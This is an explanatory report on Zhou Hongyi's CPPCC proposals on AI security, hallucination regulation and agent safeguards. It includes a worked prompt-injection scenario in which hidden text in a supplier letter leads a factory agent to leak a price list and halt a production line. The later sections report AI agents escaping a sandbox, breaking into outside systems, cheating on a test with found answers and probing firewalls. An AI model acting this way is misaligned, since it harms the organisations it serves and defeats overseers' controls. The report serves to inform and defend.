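# Zhou Hongyi's AI Safety and Security Proposals to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference

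## Zhou Hongyi, the CPPCC and the case for treating AI as both development and security

Zhou Hongyi is the founder and chairman of 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, and a member of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a body that advises the Chinese state. At the committee's annual sessions in 2024, 2025 and 2026, he put forward proposals on artificial intelligence. In some he asks the government to make AI systems harder to attack or misuse, and in others to speed up their development and spread, but he presents the two aims as a single programme.

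The company, once called Qihoo 360, trades in Shanghai as 360 Security Technology. Zhou studied computer software and then systems engineering at Xi'an Jiaotong University between 1988 and 1995, according to Securities Times' *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026*. In November 2024 the World Internet Conference made him chair of its first AI committee. He was the only entrepreneur to win such a post, according to Ren and Yang (2024) in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*.

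Zhou's interest in technology policy predates the boom in large AI models. In 2022, he wanted every smart car sold in China to pass a mandatory cybersecurity test, China Daily reported. A year later, soon after ChatGPT's release, he called for open-source projects on large AI models and closer work between companies and research institutions, according to Jiemian's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech*.

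### The CPPCC and its proposals

The CPPCC brings together China's political parties, people's organisations, prominent people without a party, and members from the country's ethnic groups and professions. It can suggest policy but cannot make law. Its national committee meets every March at the same time as the legislature, the National People's Congress, and the two meetings are known as the Two Sessions. CPPCC members sit in on the legislature's meetings without a vote.

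A proposal (*ti'an*) is a formal written suggestion, not a bill. A member can submit one alone or with others, and groups of members can submit one during a session. The CPPCC's special committees and its member parties and mass organisations can also submit proposals, according to the CPPCC National Committee.

The CPPCC screens proposals before filing them. People's Daily (2026) reported that it had received 5,865 proposals for its 2026 session by the evening of 5 March. Screeners filed 5,005, merged 451 and turned 409 into "opinions and suggestions", which do not count as filed proposals. About 85 per cent were therefore filed individually, so filing alone does little to distinguish a proposal.

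A filed proposal then goes to a body that must handle it. That body must also reply in writing under the provincial rules in the CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), which are based on the national regulation. At national level, ministries and other departments under the State Council, China's cabinet, handle most proposals. In 2023 they handled 4,525 CPPCC proposals, or 96.5 per cent of the total, according to People's Daily (2024). Senior leaders help start the process. Three weeks after the 2025 session opened, Shi Taifeng, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo, chaired a meeting on handling that year's proposals, according to Xinhua's *Meeting on handling proposals from annual political advisory session held in Beijing* (2025).

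The last step is the reply, which the sponsor must receive whether or not the government adopts the idea. The headline figure in CGTN's *99.9% handled* (2025) therefore covers how many of the 5,091 proposals filed since the 2024 session were handled, not how many were adopted. The State Council's 2023 figures are a somewhat better guide to influence. Its departments handled 12,480 submissions that year, counting both CPPCC proposals and suggestions from the legislature's deputies. By the government's own count, some 4,700 of these, more than a third, were the basis for over 2,000 policy measures.

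The CPPCC publishes totals like these, and members brief reporters on what they have submitted. The full texts of Zhou's AI proposals and any ministry replies do not seem to be public, so the available information comes from press reports and 360's own summaries. Those reports, mostly from the days around submission, describe what Zhou asked for but do not identify which ministry received the proposals.

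### What Zhou means by security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate attack). Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" for the title of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) because they judged that the document deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, had used "security" in its own English title.

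With Zhou, who has spent his career working against hackers, "security" is usually the better translation. In an August 2024 interview with China Daily (2024), he named two problems: the risks inherent in large language models, and criminals' use of AI to write attack software and build phishing websites. He proposed using AI against AI-enhanced attacks. The examples he gives reporters tend to involve an adversary, such as a fraudster with a deepfake or a hostile state. He also discusses accidental harm, most plainly in his 2025 request about models' factual errors, and in July 2026 he spoke of the risk of losing control of AI alongside its misuse.

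His requests on AI at the three sessions are listed below. Press reports do not always make clear which of them were separate proposals.

- March 2024: standards, evaluations and state support for the security of general-purpose large models.
- March 2024: smaller models built for particular industries.
- March 2024: public infrastructure for digital security.
- March 2025: flexible regulation of large models, with some tolerance of hallucination (fluent output that is false or unsupported).
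- March 2025: protection against the risks of AI agents, which are models connected to tools and accounts so that they can carry out tasks.
- March 2026: a national layout for the computing power that runs AI models.
- March 2026: public platforms on which smaller firms can build agents cheaply.
- March 2026: specialised security agents, as part of a call for faster "use of AI to govern AI".

The 2024 entries take their subjects from China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024), and the call for flexible regulation comes from China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025).

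### The 2024 proposal

The fullest account of the model-security proposal is a summary by Xu, Ji and colleagues (2024) in *全国两会代表委员热议新质生产力*, a round-up of members' proposals in the trade paper China Electronics News. It begins with Zhou's argument that Chinese companies building large models are unfamiliar with the problems AI raises in content security, data security, ethics and network security, while most security companies have little ability to research large models. As a result, he argued, model security has become a weak link in the whole supply chain.

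Zhou asked the government to hold open competitions known as *jiebang guashuai*, in which the state posts a hard problem and invites capable firms to take it on. He also asked it to give special policy support to companies with both security and AI skills, and to draw up a system of security standards for general-purpose models. Finally, he wanted it to push developers to put their models through security evaluations and connect them to security services.

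The diagnosis is plausible as an account of how the two trades developed, but the published summary contains no supporting figures or incidents, and the claim about model companies looks overstated. The model developers Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, SenseTime, Baichuan AI and Zhipu AI had just helped to draft TC260's requirements, alongside the national computer emergency response team and Topsec, a cybersecurity firm. Helping to draft requirements doesn't prove that a company can defend its models against a determined attacker, so Zhou may still have been right about network security. But it is hard to believe that these firms were unfamiliar with content security, which had been the regulators' main concern. The remedy also favours the small group of firms with both skills, and 360 says it is one of them.

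Zhou's request for standards was not very new. In July 2023 seven government bodies had issued interim measures on generative AI, and Article 17 already called for a security assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) followed that October. The final version is dated 29 February 2024, and SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, says it was officially unveiled on 4 March, the day the CPPCC session opened. China Electronics News printed Zhou's request on 5 March.

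TC260's document already listed 31 risks in training data and output, and barred developers from collecting data from any source with more than 5 per cent "illegal and unhealthy information". Companies had to assess their services and submit the results when they filed with the authorities. Anyone building on another company's foundation model had to use one on file with the authorities. The committee also told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware.

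The requirements had gaps, however, and Zhou's request makes more sense as a call to fill them. They covered only services offered to the public, which left out a model that a factory or a bank runs for its own staff. They also focused heavily on censorship. That May, China's market regulator, SAMR, published the next version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). According to CSET's introduction, it addresses some cybersecurity concerns but mainly content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It was reasonable for a security specialist to want a fuller system of standards that covered more about attacks on the models themselves. The requirements had no counterpart to the competitions, the special support and the connection to security services, which belong to industrial policy and are the more original part of Zhou's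 proposal.

More standards followed, including TC260's much broader *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. It recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and registering those that exceed a certain capability threshold or work in particular sectors.

The generative AI requirements became a national standard in April 2025 and took effect that November. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Providers must also monitor inputs for injection attacks and data theft and regularly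 check their models for backdoors, requirements that are closer to Zhou's own field. They organise their own reassessments after major updates, and the standard does not oblige them to connect to an outside security service. Introducing the English version, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET's translators doubted that the authorities could fully enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

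None of this shows that Zhou's proposal had an effect, since TC260 was working on the subject months before he raised it. The list of drafters suggests another way 360 could have influenced the outcome. Beijing Qihoo Technology, part of the 360 group, helped draft the 2025 standard, whereas no 360 company took part in the 2024 document.

### Catching up with the United States

Zhou called security the cornerstone and baseline of all development when he presented the 2024 proposal. Taken literally, that puts security first, but his other remarks that week emphasized speed.

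OpenAI had recently shown Sora, a system that makes realistic video from a written description, and Zhou thought it showed how far China lagged behind the United States. In China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024), he said that China would find it hard for the moment to build a general model better than OpenAI's GPT-4, but could close the gap within one to two years. He argued that Chinese companies learn fast once the direction is clear, especially when others release open-source work. He also said that the US Department of Defense had strengthened its cooperation with OpenAI, which had dropped a clause banning military use of its AI. He concluded that China had to plan ahead and aim for the lead, because AI affected "the country's fate".

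Zhou also argued that China's advantage lay in its many industries, so it should build models into business processes as well as pursue frontier models. *Xiaomi's Lei Jun, Other Tech Bosses Submit AI Proposals* (Lv, 2024) reported his argument that some specialised fields need models with no more than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that 100 billion would be unnecessary.

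Zhou links the two aims in one sentence of 360's digest of his interviews, *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*. He said that competition over general-purpose models was no longer purely technical, and that China should take their security seriously early on to avoid constraints in future international competition. This view treats security as a competitive asset, which is close to official doctrine. TC260's framework calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and, in the next line, for giving priority to innovation.

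By March 2026 Zhou had developed the idea into what he calls the "six forces model", which consists of electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) describes how they fit together. Agents use computing power to turn a model's general abilities into specialised skill. People who know both AI and the business guide the agents, security systems protect them, and the result is steady productivity.

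Most of the requests that went with the model concerned growth. Zhou expected billions of agents to sharply increase demand for inference computing, the computing used to run trained models. He wanted national coordination of this capacity with regional adjustments, fast and dense computing clusters near industrial centres, and a way to shift resources between regions as demand moves, according to Lv and Zhu in *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*. He also wanted China to develop its own inference chips so that the supply chain would be under domestic control. He asked government departments to lead in building public platforms that combine models with industry tools and help small and medium-sized firms through the whole process of making an agent. His security request was that the state support companies with both security and AI skills, the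 same group as in 2024, this time to build security agents.

Development and security often support each other. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if a malicious email can hijack the agent, so better security may well lead to wider use. The two aims conflict when security takes time or money. An evaluation is a weak safeguard unless it can delay a release, and such delays will sometimes slow a company that is trying to catch up with OpenAI. Zhou gave no rule for such cases in his published remarks in 2024 and 2026. He did address a specific trade-off in his 2025 request on hallucination, where he favored development and argued against restricting models' creativity merely for the sake of accuracy.

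The public platforms raise a similar problem. They would give small firms access to agents, and Zhou lists weak security capabilities among the obstacles to wider use of AI. If the platforms launch before these firms are protected, they will increase the number of targets he warns about. His reliance on other people's open-source work also carries a risk, because flaws in a foundation model pass to whatever developers build on it, according to TC260's framework.

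Zhou also uses the word "security" in two senses. When he discusses evaluations, he means that AI systems should resist attack and misuse, but when he discusses the Pentagon, he means China's national security and concludes that China should move faster. An argument from national security can justify cutting short the evaluations needed to make AI systems secure, and using one word for both makes this conflict easy to miss.

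Official recognition of Zhou's proposals has so far gone to data security rather than AI models. In January 2026 the CPPCC National Committee (2026) announced its 100 outstanding proposals of 2025, about 2 per cent of those on file. They reportedly include one by Zhou on the security of data flows and none of his on AI models. The announcement gives the full list only as an image, and its text does not mention him. The selectors considered the quality of each proposal and recommendations from the bodies that had handled it, so a place on the list suggests that somebody in government found the proposal useful. Only proposals from 2025 were eligible, which rules out his 2024 proposal on model security and everything from 2026. The omission of his 2025 requests on AI is weak evidence of indifference, since about 98 per cent of filed proposals were not selected.

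## Hallucination and the request for lenient regulation

In March 2025, Zhou asked regulators for "flexible" regulation that would tolerate some hallucination by large models. If a hallucination caused an ordinary error, the authorities should let the company correct itself before shutting down the service or removing it from the market. He suggested borrowing from the "safe harbour" principle, which shields internet platforms from liability for material that their users post. He argued that more companies might then repeat the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models made headlines that January.

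The fullest account comes from Ma, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*, a set of interviews for the newspaper Global Times. Zhou's argument there runs roughly as follows:

- Hallucination is an inherent trait of large models, and nobody can eliminate it.
- It is also the source of their creativity, so scientific research and progress towards artificial general intelligence depend on it.
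- Developers can correct it with techniques such as retrieval-augmented generation, which compares a model's output with specialist documents or the live web.
- Regulators should therefore tolerate it within limits and treat ordinary errors lightly.

In the same interview, Zhou also discussed leaks from companies' knowledge bases and attacks on AI agents, and he wanted more protection against these risks rather than more tolerance of them. He said hallucination was "not entirely" a security problem.

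Two of these claims sit awkwardly together. If retrieval can correct hallucinations, a regulator may reasonably ask why a company did not use it.

### Is hallucination inherent?

Theory supports Zhou here, up to a point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They compare it with a simpler task, in which a program only has to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must also generate errors, and they prove a lower bound:

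error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ, which is usually small after pretraining, measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern links a person to a date, so the model can do little better than guess whether an unfamiliar birthday is correct. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts, even if the data contain no mistakes.

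But the bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless. Developers can use later training to encourage a model to admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests on which developers compete. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention.

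Another line of theory shows that any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, however good its training, but those inputs can still be a tiny share of what people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) shows that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can become negligible.

In tests, some models avoid hallucination much better than others. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese for the University of Hong Kong's business school, which released the results in September 2025. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and second. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro led the Chinese models but was well behind the best American ones. Overall, the models were better at keeping to the context they were given than at getting facts right.

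Such a gap suggests that how often a model hallucinates depends partly on how its developer built and trained it, though some hallucination may be inherent. Zhou is right that regulators can't demand perfection, but they can still ask why one company's model hallucinates more than another's. Leniency could also work against his wish to catch up with the United States, because it would give Chinese developers less reason to close the gap.

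### Inventing a hypothesis and misstating a fact

In Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), Zhou says that a model without hallucinations wouldn't be intelligent, and that hallucination can help to imagine new drug molecules or protein structures. Many researchers share this intuition, and *HIDE and Seek* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, notes that people often consider them essential to models' creativity. The intuition also has some theoretical support. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output.

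The drug example, however, conflates proposing a hypothesis with reporting a falsehood. A model that proposes an untested molecule is offering a candidate for a laboratory to test. It hallucinates if it reports that the molecule cured patients in a trial that never took place. Both outputs may come from the same ability to combine ideas in new ways, and training that suppressed this ability would be a real loss. But a chemist has no use for the fictitious trial, and a model can label its conjectures as conjectures. Zhou's point is a good reason to let models speculate, but not to tolerate an invented criminal record or a wrong dose.

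### Correcting errors by retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model relevant documents to consult before it answers, such as when a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a kettle.

1. The shop has already split its documents into short passages, and a program has converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The program converts the customer's question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. One states that customers can return kitchen appliances within 14 days.
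3. The program adds this passage to the model's prompt, next to the question.
4. The model answers that she has 14 days, and may cite the passage.

Without the passage, the model might have answered "30 days" because many other shops allow that. If the shop used to allow 30 days and never deleted the old policy, the search could return that page. The model would then probably answer "30 days" and cite a company document, which would make the error more convincing.

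Retrieving the right passage doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024) describes how models can rely more on what they absorbed in training than on the text in the prompt. Searching the open web adds the risk of bad sources. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of errors also covers models that search and retrieve. There is good reason to expect RAG to reduce errors, particularly when a company keeps its own documents in order, but "correct" overstates what it does.

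### The safe harbour analogy

Safe harbour rules are best known from internet copyright law. A video site can't check every upload against every copyright, so the law limits its liability. If a film's owner notifies the site of a pirated copy and the site promptly removes it, the site owes no damages for having hosted it, though the person who uploaded it remains liable. The site can lose this protection even without a notice if the infringement was too obvious to miss, an exception known in China as the "red flag" rule.

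A language model fits this scheme badly because it produces the content itself. When a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for someone, there is usually no uploader to sue, so shielding the company could leave the victim with no one to hold liable. Removal is also harder, since the model may generate the same falsehood again in different words. Someone also has to spot the error before anyone can send a notice, which is harder than spotting a pirated film on public view because a chatbot's answer often appears only once, to a person who asked because she didn't know. The analogy does hold in one respect, since a provider cannot check every answer in advance, just as a video site cannot check every upload.

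Some courts have been reluctant to extend such protection. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected an AI platform's safe harbour defence even though it accepted that the platform had not directly created the infringing images of the superhero Ultraman. Users had made and shared the models that generated them. DLA Piper (2026) reported that a German court refused to treat a company's chatbot as a third party and held the managing directors responsible for the chatbot's claims.

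Zhou also applies the safe harbour principle, which limits a platform's liability to people it has harmed, to a request that mainly concerns what regulators may do to a service. Regulators could give a company time to fix its model before shutting the service down, and the company could still compensate anyone the model had injured. Zhou's case would have been easier to accept if he had separated regulatory action from liability.

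### Chinese rules and court rulings

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI were already fairly lenient about accuracy. Article 4 requires providers to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that this is a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. The measures also require respect for other people's reputation and privacy. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 allows the authorities to warn a provider and order it to correct a violation by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

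Much of what Zhou wanted was therefore already in the rules. He may have worried about how officials applied them, but neither interview mentions a service that regulators had closed over an ordinary factual error. A later campaign by China's internet regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That total doesn't show how many of them, if any, had only made unintentional factual errors.

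The first Chinese ruling on liability for a hallucination came in December 2025 and favored the developer. A man surnamed Liang had asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it responded that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

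Song and Wu (2026) set out the court's reasoning in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*. The chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had never agreed to honour the chatbot's output. The court classed generative AI as a service, not a product, so Liang had to show that the company was at fault. It held that a provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy, such as RAG. The company had met these three duties, and Liang had not proved any loss.

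The court also worried that liability without fault could hold back the industry. Zhou's position is similar, but the court made leniency conditional on warnings and reasonable precautions. Its reasoning also uses Zhou's point about RAG against companies, because the technique exists and a company that doesn't use it or something comparable may be at fault.

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, fared worse in a case that ended in Nanjing in 2026. Its AI answers had falsely stated that a local lawyer was sentenced to three years in prison, and showed a photograph of him in his robes. He complained repeatedly, but the claim never fully disappeared. Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of a young technology. The court found Baidu at fault and ordered a written apology, but awarded no damages because the technology was immature and the company had taken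 some remedial steps, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026).

Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reported that the judges treated Baidu as a producer and publisher of content, with a higher duty to check it. The false answer had begun with "according to search results", so an answer that appeared to be based on retrieval could still be wrong. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, told Legal Daily that safe harbour could not excuse Baidu, because its system had created new false content.

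China's highest court nevertheless adopted a version of the analogy eighteen months after Zhou proposed it. The Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) makes fault the general basis of liability for harm involving AI unless a law provides otherwise. Under Article 7, a provider is liable if its model's output violates rights such as reputation or privacy and the provider fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the drafters borrowed from safe harbour because they thought such cases were similar enough to older online disputes. There is no sign that Zhou influenced them.

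The court's version is narrower than his. It covers compensation but not a regulator's power to close a service, and its notice rule does not cover a user who simply relies on a wrong answer. That user must generally prove fault, as Liang tried to do. The court's adjudication committee also insisted that companies could not profit without bearing responsibility, and left room to apply the red flag rule. The document guides judges in applying existing law rather than creating new law, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

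### Who decides which errors are ordinary?

Zhou makes an exception for medicine, law and finance, where he calls hallucination a very serious problem. In the published accounts of his request, he does not suggest who should draw the line. This matters because people often put medical and legal questions to general-purpose chatbots. An exception limited to specialised products would miss many of the dangerous answers, while one covering every answer on those subjects would place almost every chatbot under the strict rule some of the time. Companies that provide AI services, including 360, also have an interest in a broad definition of "ordinary".

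The two Chinese cases show the weakness of relying on a list of industries. A false statement about a university campus belongs to none of Zhou's three fields, yet it could lead an applicant to lose a place. Baidu made its error in a general search service, not a legal product. The Hangzhou court looked instead at what might go wrong. It expected direct warnings where users' important interests were at stake and higher technical standards in areas such as healthcare and psychological counselling. Legal scholars cited in Legal Daily would similarly allow lighter checks on entertainment news but require an authoritative database or several independent sources before a system links a named person to a crime.

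Judging errors by their likely harm is less predictable for companies, and courts usually do it only after someone complains. A regulator could set some of the categories in advance and leave the rest to judges. Either would need to treat agents separately. In May 2025, Zhou warned that a hallucination could lead an agent to send an important email by mistake or stop a production line, according to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (2025). Correcting the model afterwards would not undo either mistake.

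## AI agents and using AI to secure AI

While he asked for leniency on hallucination, Zhou wanted stronger protection for the AI systems that governments and companies run internally. In March 2025 he expected many of them to connect specialised models to their own documents and deploy them as agents. Ma and colleagues report his warning that a weakness in any of three layers could spread failure through an organisation's whole production environment:

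- The base model is the large model underneath the system. Zhou feared that its hallucinations would mislead people who make policy, interpret the law or take business decisions.
- The knowledge base is the store of internal documents that the model may consult. He feared that people with no right to see them would extract secrets simply by asking, since the model tells anyone whatever it can find.
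- The agent connects the model to email, IT and control systems. He feared that an attack on it would set off a chain of failures, from harmful emails to halted production lines and physical damage.

A single prompt injection can pass through all three layers. The attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, to make the model follow them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Zhou did not mention prompt injection in his March interviews, but that May he called it a weakness of large models, according to Huanqiu.

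### A prompt injection in a factory

Suppose a buyer at a pump factory asks the company's AI assistant to summarise a supplier's letter and email the summary to her manager. The assistant can search internal files, send email and change production line settings. An attacker has broken into the supplier's account and added instructions to the letter in white type, which the buyer can't see. The instructions are to send the factory's confidential price list to an outside address and then put a production line into maintenance mode.

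1. The base model reads the hidden paragraph along with the rest of the letter and treats it as part of the task.
2. The assistant searches the knowledge base with its own login, which opens every file, and finds the price list.
3. The agent emails the list to the attacker and stops the line. The buyer's manager receives a normal summary, so neither of them has any reason to suspect the letter.

The layers show where each kind of damage occurs, but a company that secured them one by one could overlook the common cause.

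Zhou also said that traditional security products could not deal effectively with problems such as hallucination. That is fair for hallucination and the hidden paragraph, but much less so for his knowledge-base example, which is largely an old problem of access control. If the assistant looks up files for each question and searches only those the person asking may open, a warehouse worker can't get the price list from it. This check doesn't help if the company has trained the model on the files, because the model may then reproduce their contents for anybody.

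The check also would not stop this attack if the buyer herself is allowed to open the price list, because the assistant would be using her legitimate access for the attacker's purposes. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem.

### What the slogan covers

Zhou's answer is *yi mo zhi mo*, or "using AI to secure AI". In the narrow sense, it means using large models trained for security work to solve the security problems of other large models. In the same May 2025 speech, he also used the phrase more broadly, to mean using security models to upgrade digital defences in general. The slogan's third character changed from 制 ("restrain") in 2025 to the identically pronounced 治 ("govern") in 2026.

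At least three different things go under this name:

- Filtering models read what goes into another model or comes out of it, and block whatever looks dangerous. At the pump factory, one might spot the hidden paragraph in the letter or the price list in the outgoing email.
- Security agents defend networks by searching code for flaws, sorting through alarms and tracing intrusions. One might have found the weakness through which the attacker entered the supplier's account. They protect computer systems of every kind, whether or not those systems use AI.
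- Agent controls limit what an agent may do. The factory could require a manager's approval before the assistant changes anything on the production line. Such a control may need no AI at all.

Only filtering models fit the slogan literally. Evidence that an agent can find thousands of software flaws does not show that it can recognise a malicious sentence in a letter.

### The requests of 2025 and 2026

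To put the idea into practice, Zhou asked government departments in 2025 to adopt policies encouraging "chain-leading" firms, which coordinate an industry's suppliers and customers, to develop protection for all three layers. The support would go to firms with complete "security plus AI" solutions built on security models, and would help them turn research into products faster.

He also wanted chain-leading firms to form a large-model security alliance with suppliers, research institutions and end users. Members would share technical results, test products within the alliance, and promote them more widely once they were mature and stable. Including end users was sensible because a factory knows better than a software company what happens when a production line stops. But the firms leading the tests would also be selling the products, and the published request doesn't include an outside evaluator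 or criteria for maturity.

By March 2026, Zhou was describing a more active threat. In another Global Times interview, Ma's *智能体或改变网络安全格局* (2026), he named three challenges: traditional defences relied too much on fixed rules and manual review, "hacker agents" were on the rise, and AI systems had their own problems, including software flaws and poor alignment with human values. Cars, robots and drones could carry AI systems' errors into the physical world.

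According to Zhou, a hacker agent contains the experience of skilled human hackers, and anyone with enough computing power can make many copies that attack automatically around the clock. He argued that this turns a contest between people into an unequal one between people and machines. He said global monitoring already showed that hacker agents were an important means of attack, but he gave no figures.

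Zhou sought state support for security agents, including, according to China Daily, some that handle vulnerabilities and others that trace attacks to their source. He wanted them used in critical information infrastructure, the networks that essential services depend on, and in the industrial internet, which links factory equipment.

Zhou's slogan was nearly the same in 2026 as in 2025, but he named different products. In 2025 he asked for protection of models, knowledge bases and agents, whereas the security agents he named in 2026 protect networks in general. They would help against hackers and might find flaws in AI software, but would do little about poor alignment with human values, which he had just listed as a problem.

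Zhou had high hopes for agents that find vulnerabilities. He predicted that people might eventually let AI write and maintain all code, which would produce far more flawed code than human experts could inspect. Security companies have long assumed that large programs will always contain flaws and have concentrated on stopping intruders who exploit them. Zhou suggested that if AI removed half the flaws and could not find the rest, hackers might not find them either.

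That holds only if the hackers' model is no better than the defenders'. In June, Zhou warned that American organisations could scan Chinese software with Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws, while Chinese companies had no access to it. Even after defenders find a flaw, every organisation that runs the program still has to install the patch.

### From hackers to the agent's own conduct

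Later in 2026, Zhou spoke more about what an agent might do without any attacker. On 19 April, he discussed "lobster" agents, nicknamed after OpenClaw, an agent that can use the tools on a person's computer and download new ones. Huanqiu's *周鸿祎谈AI风险* (2026) reported his view that AI was moving from conversation to carrying out tasks, and that companies using agents faced unpredictable behaviour and new forms of attack. He again proposed security agents as the answer.

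In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, during an evaluation of their security skills. They reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Qiushi's *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), which introduces a video interview with Zhou, describes two popular interpretations, that AI had "awakened" or that OpenAI had staged the incident for publicity. Zhou rejected the idea of an awakening. Sina's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026), which also promotes 360's products, reports that he called the escape a "goal-driven" loss of control without malice or self-awareness. He expected more such incidents if the industry kept loosening safety constraints while rapidly developing agents.

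By September, Zhou had added loss of control to his list of the main threats, which already included automated discovery of flaws and automated attacks. CNFOL's *网络空间安全论坛开幕* (2026) reported a speech in Tianjin on 2 September in which he set out two lines of defence. The first is meant to make the model secure and its output trustworthy. The second would control agents throughout their life cycle with mechanisms that can audit, intervene and block. Yicai (2026) also reported his call for these controls.

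At the pump factory, an audit record would show that the supplier's letter had prompted the search for the price list. An employee could intervene by pausing the assistant partway through, and blocking would stop the email from being sent. The audit record alone would only explain the leak afterwards. Later that month, Zhou added that agents working together could pass errors to one another or exceed their authority, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *全球公共安全合作论坛上周鸿祎发声* (2026). Monitoring each agent separately might miss these problems.

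Zhou made his strongest claim about loss of control in October, when he called it certain and unavoidable in TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), an interview with Liu Xiangming, a co-founder of the technology news site. The claim is weaker than it sounds because he defines the term so broadly that some loss of control is almost bound to happen. His definition includes misuse by criminals, random errors such as hallucination, and agents that harm people while pursuing an assigned goal. He left open how much damage loss of control would do, and doubted that the results would be very serious today.

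Zhou also argued that a strong enough goal overrides the moral rules that developers have tried to instil in an AI agent. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and nobody would deploy an agent without giving it a goal. An agent may need ten steps to finish a job and treat all of them as justified, even if one conflicts with human interests. TMTPost sums up his position by saying that AI does not have to become conscious before it betrays people.

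Zhou cited incidents inside 360 as evidence. During a security test, an agent found the answers in another directory on the hard disk and used them to cheat. OpenClaw agents on an internal network probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases. He blamed the lack of a "harness", meaning software that governs what an agent may do, and said keeping OpenClaw inside a company was more dangerous than a virus. In March, he had described OpenClaw's ability to download new tools as part of its appeal.

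These are anecdotes, but they fit the OpenAI incident, in which, according to Zhou, the models did extraordinary things to score well on a test. They support his view that an agent can cause harm without malice, but they do not establish his claim that every model tends to stop at nothing, or that better training could not weaken this tendency.

He thought the American companies that publicise such incidents exaggerated them to show how powerful their models were, and that they wanted strict regulation partly to keep competitors out. But he rejected the view, which he said some people in China hold, that AI safety is a second "Star Wars" programme designed to trick the country into slowing down.

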